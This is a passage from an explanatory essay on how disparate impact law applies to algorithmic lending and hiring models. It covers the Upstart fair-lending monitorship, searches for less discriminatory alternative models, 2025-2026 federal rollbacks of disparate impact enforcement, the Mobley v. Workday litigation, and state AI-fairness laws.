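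Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes one such search. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for looking further, so the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and retuned the model's settings for them. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, and lower scores are better. Because the score varies with the borrowers in the test, the monitor calculated the score's standard error, which was 10 points, and decided to accept any alternative that scored no more than 10 points worse than the current model.

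Two candidates stood out. Model 2 was 4.8 points worse and raised the ratio for Black applicants somewhat. Model 4 was 15.3 points worse but raised the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group tested. The monitor estimated that the number of accepted loans would rise by 3.7% with Model 2 and 10.5% with Model 4, which would bring Upstart more fees. The expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans would fall by 3.6% with Model 2 and 12.2% with Model 4. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the original model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended the method instead.

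Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, by the time Relman Colfax published its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). But it rejected the recommended allowance for lost accuracy. Upstart compares two models directly on the same borrowers, and it argued that investors care too much about accuracy for it to accept the less accurate one.

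The two tests can give different results for the invented lender. With 10,000 borrowers, the standard error of Model A's accuracy is about 0.32 percentage points. Model B is 0.3 points less accurate, which is less than one standard error, so it passes the monitor's kind of test. Now suppose that the models make different predictions for 200 borrowers, and that A is right about 115 of them and B about 85. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 5% of the time. Model B therefore seems to be slightly worse, and it fails Upstart's kind of test.

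Upstart's test is better at establishing which model is more accurate, because both models face the same borrowers and much of the luck cancels out. But the monitor was right to ask whether the difference matters to the business. In one of its experiments, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on the original data was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the variables.)

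The monitor's allowance is still an odd way to decide what matters, because it shrinks as the testing gets more thorough. Relman Colfax calculated that with Upstart's larger number of test rounds, the 10 points would be closer to 5. But measuring a small loss of accuracy more carefully doesn't change how much it costs investors. A limit in dollars would make more sense, although the available profit estimates are rough because they assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right.

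A lender that refuses to accept any loss in performance will rarely adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the current model to score well on one measure, so an alternative will often score a little worse on it. In Relman Colfax's experience this is common, even though the theory of multiplicity predicts equally accurate alternatives. Some lenders still object to tiny losses, and one vendor told Black and colleagues about modelers who called a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy measure meaningful. Another vendor raised a question that a lender would find hard to answer in court: if lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, why can't they accept the same loss to reduce a disparity?

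### Can the fairer model invite a lawsuit too?

King and Wang object that adopting a less discriminatory alternative may invite claims of reverse discrimination. In the example, Model B approves 84 fewer white borrowers than Model A. A white borrower whom only Model A would have approved might sue, saying that the lender changed models because of race.

The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* offers some support for this. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case over the exam.

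There are two good replies. First, the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, and the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. A company that searches for a fairer model before deployment is at that design stage. The second reply relies on model multiplicity. If several models predict default equally well, no applicant has a claim to the one that favors him, and Model B applies the same rule to every applicant without knowing anyone's race.

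These replies are strongest when the company uses race data only to measure finished models and choose between them, and weaker when it also uses the data in training, as with the λ term. Many lenders avoid anything close to using race data in training. One lets modelers run an automatic bias check during development, but limits the number of runs because it fears that 150 would amount to an indirect way of using race. Black and colleagues think the industry exaggerates the legal risk, and report that its caution leaves lenders with less effective methods.

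### What goes in the file

A useful record for the invented lender would include the tolerance and the date it was set, the test data, the results for all three models, and the reason for choosing B. According to one vendor in the interviews, lenders that want to launch a model with a disparate impact already prepare a similar memo for regulators, which covers the model's variables, its performance, the tests, any alternatives they found, and why they did or didn't use them.

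The governance chapter of NIST Special Publication 1270, which Burt and Hall helped write, recommends written policies, monitoring after deployment, a way for people to challenge a result, and a person or team responsible for managing bias. Assigning responsibility matters because fair lending staff often only advise. An engineer told Black and colleagues that executives may decide an alternative model isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

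Good records can also help a plaintiff. The lender's file shows that it knew about Model C and rejected it, so the plaintiff doesn't have to find that model independently. Companies therefore often have lawyers direct the testing, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the results confidential. That privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, such as how many Black applicants the model approved. A company also generally can't tell a court that it searched diligently while refusing to hand over its records of the search. Regulation B has a separate privilege for lenders' tests of themselves, but it covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as applicants, and not statistical analyses of existing loan files.

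A company has to decide early which documents it would want a judge to read. These should include the factual record of its search for a fairer model, but not its lawyers' opinions about its chances of losing. If it keeps everything privileged, it gives up most of the benefit Burt promises from keeping records.

In a January 2025 essay, Burt wrote that reviews of AI systems take three to six months because lawyers and data scientists work apart. In lending, some of that separation is deliberate. Many banks don't let the people who build a model see data on race, or even the results of the disparate impact tests, so that nobody can accuse them of building race into it. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the modelers would hear that they had to change the model, but not what was wrong with it. Some lenders have begun to let one team build the best-performing model it can, freeze it,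 and only then test it for disparate impact.

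## Do these laws still bind companies in 2026?

These laws still bind companies, but federal agencies have mostly stopped enforcing the part that covers disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can tell agencies which cases to bring and which regulations to reconsider, but can't repeal a statute or stop a rejected applicant from suing under one.

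Trump argued in his order that the law should guarantee "equality of opportunity, not outcomes", and that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever groups' results differ. HUD (2026) quoted both passages in January when it proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. In an August proposal covering the programs it funds, HUD (2026) repeated the order's complaint that employers who fear lawsuits avoid genuine tests of skill. HUD added that an organization can't judge its legal risk without counting people by race, and that it then faces pressure to even out the numbers by treating races differently.

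Civil rights groups reply that the rule applies only to unnecessary barriers. NFHA warns in its press release *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* that lenders will now feel free to use models that "unnecessarily exclude creditworthy people". Its president, Lisa Rice, said that neither the statute nor the court decisions had changed.

The civil rights groups are right that the law does not presume discrimination from a racial imbalance alone. The Supreme Court has said that such an imbalance does not make even an initial case, and Duke Power could have kept its diploma rule if it had shown that diplomas predicted good work. The worry about racial balancing is harder to dismiss, because Burt asks companies to measure results by race and then look for a model with a smaller gap, which is close to what HUD objects to.

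All three federal statutes still ban disparate treatment. For disparate impact, the position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| Law | Basis for disparate impact claims | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA (credit) | Disputed | The CFPB says the Act doesn't allow them | Must persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong |
| Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | HUD gives priority to intentional discrimination | Can sue |
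| Title VII (jobs) | Text of the statute since 1991 | The Justice Department calls the EEOC's rules unconstitutional | Can sue |

### Credit

Burt's argument has weakened most in lending. The CFPB's rule of April 22, 2026, in force since July 21, removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. The regulation previously stated that Congress had intended the test to apply to credit.

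The CFPB bases its position on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase and bars discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected traits.

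The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A Senate report shows that Congress modeled ECOA on the approach in *Griggs*. Regulators wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, and in 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies agreed that borrowers could bring claims under it. Congress has amended the Act several times without objecting. NCLC also argues that the words "on the basis of" support its reading, because the Court in *Griggs* was interpreting similar language.

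That last argument is weak. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination "on the ground of" race in federally funded programs, and the Supreme Court reads it as covering only intentional discrimination. The legislative history is a better argument, but today's justices give less weight to committee reports than the justices of the 1970s did. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

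Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, along with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two businesses, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS is a consulting firm whose experts Burt recommended to readers in 2020, and SolasAI sells software for finding less discriminatory models. Both businesses stand to lose work if lenders stop testing, though that doesn't affect what the statute means. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, is one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs.

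The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Judge Beryl Howell set deadlines of September 29 for the plaintiffs' main brief, November 10 for the CFPB's, and January 12, 2027, for the last brief.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts federal court on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists the same three challenged changes as in the Washington case: the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups. Appeals from the two courts go to different circuits, which could disagree.

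A win for the plaintiffs might not settle what ECOA means. They also object to how the CFPB made the rule, including a comment period of only 32 days and its handling of more than 60,000 comments. If a judge struck the rule down on those grounds alone, the old regulation would return, but the CFPB could try again to change it.

For now, the hypothetical lender that uses home ownership to predict defaults does not violate the new Regulation B, even if a fairer model would work just as well. The official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed or applied them intending to favor or disfavor a group. Regulation B still requires lenders to keep records and to notify applicants they turn down.

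A rejected borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but she has to convince the judge that the CFPB has misread the law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. That helps her challenge the new rule, though it would have weakened the old one too.

She will get little help from federal regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* reports a similar retreat at the Federal Trade Commission. These changes matter in practice because lenders searched for fairer models largely to satisfy examiners.

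### Housing

The same borrower would be in a stronger position if she had applied for a mortgage. *Inclusive Communities* still stands, and the Fair Housing Act covers home purchase loans, home equity loans and loans for repairs. A bank that uses one scoring method for both mortgages and credit cards therefore still has a reason under federal law to test that method for disparate impact.

HUD's January 2026 proposal would delete the regulation that sets out who must prove what in these cases. Husch Blackwell still listed the proposal as pending while HUD was taking comments on its August supplement, which were due by October 9. HUD wrote that repeal would not "affect any rights or obligations", because courts would go on interpreting the Act. That is mostly true, but without a common federal rule, courts in different parts of the country may come to disagree about the burden of proof.

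HUD was already trying to weaken the regulation when Burt wrote in 2020. A 2019 draft would have protected some defendants whose model came from a recognized outside company that set industry standards. This would have given lenders a reason to buy a model and ask few questions about it. HUD issued a final rule in September 2020, but a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect. In 2023, HUD restored its 2013 version.

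HUD's enforcement has changed faster than its regulation. NCLC's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) describes September 2025 HUD guidance that prioritized cases of intentional discrimination. HUD also withdrew a 2016 document on how to prove disparate impact after *Inclusive Communities*. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the guidance in March 2026. According to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD’s fair housing policy* (2026), they accuse HUD of threatening to revoke the certification of state and local agencies that enforce fair housing laws.

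### Employment and the Workday case

No agency can remove disparate impact from the text of Title VII, so the Justice Department has attacked the EEOC's rules for applying it. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the department's opinion of June 9, 2026, which treats disparate impact as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination" and allows liability only when the effects strongly suggest intent. On that view, *Griggs* might have been decided differently, because the lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate.

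The DOJ opinion matters to federal lawyers. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it does not amend Title VII or bind courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, adds that private plaintiffs can still sue. They normally have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but they can go to court after the agency closes it. However, they have lost an agency that could investigate an employer at public expense.

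The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate against applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. The EEOC had supported Mobley on that theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted.

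Lin's most recent major ruling, on June 22, 2026, went mostly against Workday. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law can apply even to people outside the state who seek jobs outside it, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

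The court has decided only that the plaintiffs may try to prove their case, not that Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

The next dispute is over whether they can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action under the federal age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse to certify the classes the plaintiffs want for their other claims. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, most of these people will probably drop their claims, because few could afford an expert to analyze a hiring model for a single lost job.

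### The states and Burt's prediction

Burt correctly predicted in 2020 that new rules on AI fairness were coming, although most have come from states and cities. Many apply the old idea of disparate impact to software, which supports his larger claim that companies could prepare by studying existing law.

Illinois, for example, now prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They allow a court to consider whether a company tested its system for bias, and they require employers to keep the system's data for four years. Both provisions closely match Burt's advice. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover jobs, housing and lending.

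AFSA, a trade group for lenders, lists Illinois and New Jersey in its *September White Paper* (2026) among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law. NCLC points out that the CFPB's reading of ECOA should carry little weight with a state court interpreting its own statute. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

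In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up a testing and oversight program. The college default rate resembles Burt's home ownership example. The state did not need an AI-specific law to bring the case.

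AI-specific laws have done less well. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review, and Colorado still hasn't told companies how to test for discrimination.

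### Do the old laws suit algorithms at all?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law works better on algorithms than on the human decisions it was written for. Many other legal scholars think the old statutes Burt relies on are poorly suited to algorithms.

Their argument starts from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which women sued over the pay and promotion decisions of thousands of store managers. The Supreme Court would not let about 1.5 million claims proceed together, because managers who each use their own judgment are not following a common practice. An algorithm, however, applies the same criteria to everyone. Lin called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" when she provisionally approved the age collective.

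An expert can also run a model again with different inputs, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment. Kim and Eisler see no special problem in a model's opacity, because people's reasoning is opaque too, and the first step of a claim compares inputs with results, which doesn't require knowing how the model reached them. They add that a company will find it harder to prove it needs a model if its own engineers can't explain it.

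Critics have a good argument that the business need defense weakens these laws. Pauline Kim (not the Kim of Kim and Eisler) argued in 2017 that the doctrine is "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring. Developers build a model by searching for whatever correlates with the outcome they want, so if that correlation is enough to justify the model, almost any model will pass. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst raised much the same problem in 2016. Kim and Eisler expect courts to make companies justify particular inputs and weights, but a court might accept evidence that the whole model predicts well, which would make an opaque model easier to defend than a manager's hunch.

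Workday's latest filings may also weaken the claim that an algorithm is a single practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says the plaintiffs are challenging three features, that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. If those facts are correct, the case looks a little more like *Wal-Mart* than Kim and Eisler suggest. Their argument is strongest for a lender that runs one model on all its applicants.

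Kim and Eisler accept that few plaintiffs have won such cases, and blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they see only their own result. Mobley had unusually strong hints. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often outside business hours and once less than an hour after applying. Even so, he couldn't see how other applicants had done.

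Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Civil rights groups could send made-up applications through a system, as they have long sent testers to landlords. Companies that use algorithms could be required to report their results by protected class, and regulators could have a right to inspect those totals. Made-up applications are good at showing whether a model reacts to a name or a gap in employment, but much worse at measuring disparate impact, which depends on who really applies. Reporting and inspection would make it possible to measure that impact, but they would need new legislation or regulations, so Kim and Eisler are closer to the people calling for new law than they admit.

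They also concede that finding a disparity may be easier than fixing it. A company may have to consider race to redesign its model. The Supreme Court has become steadily more hostile to that, in its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions and again in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case.
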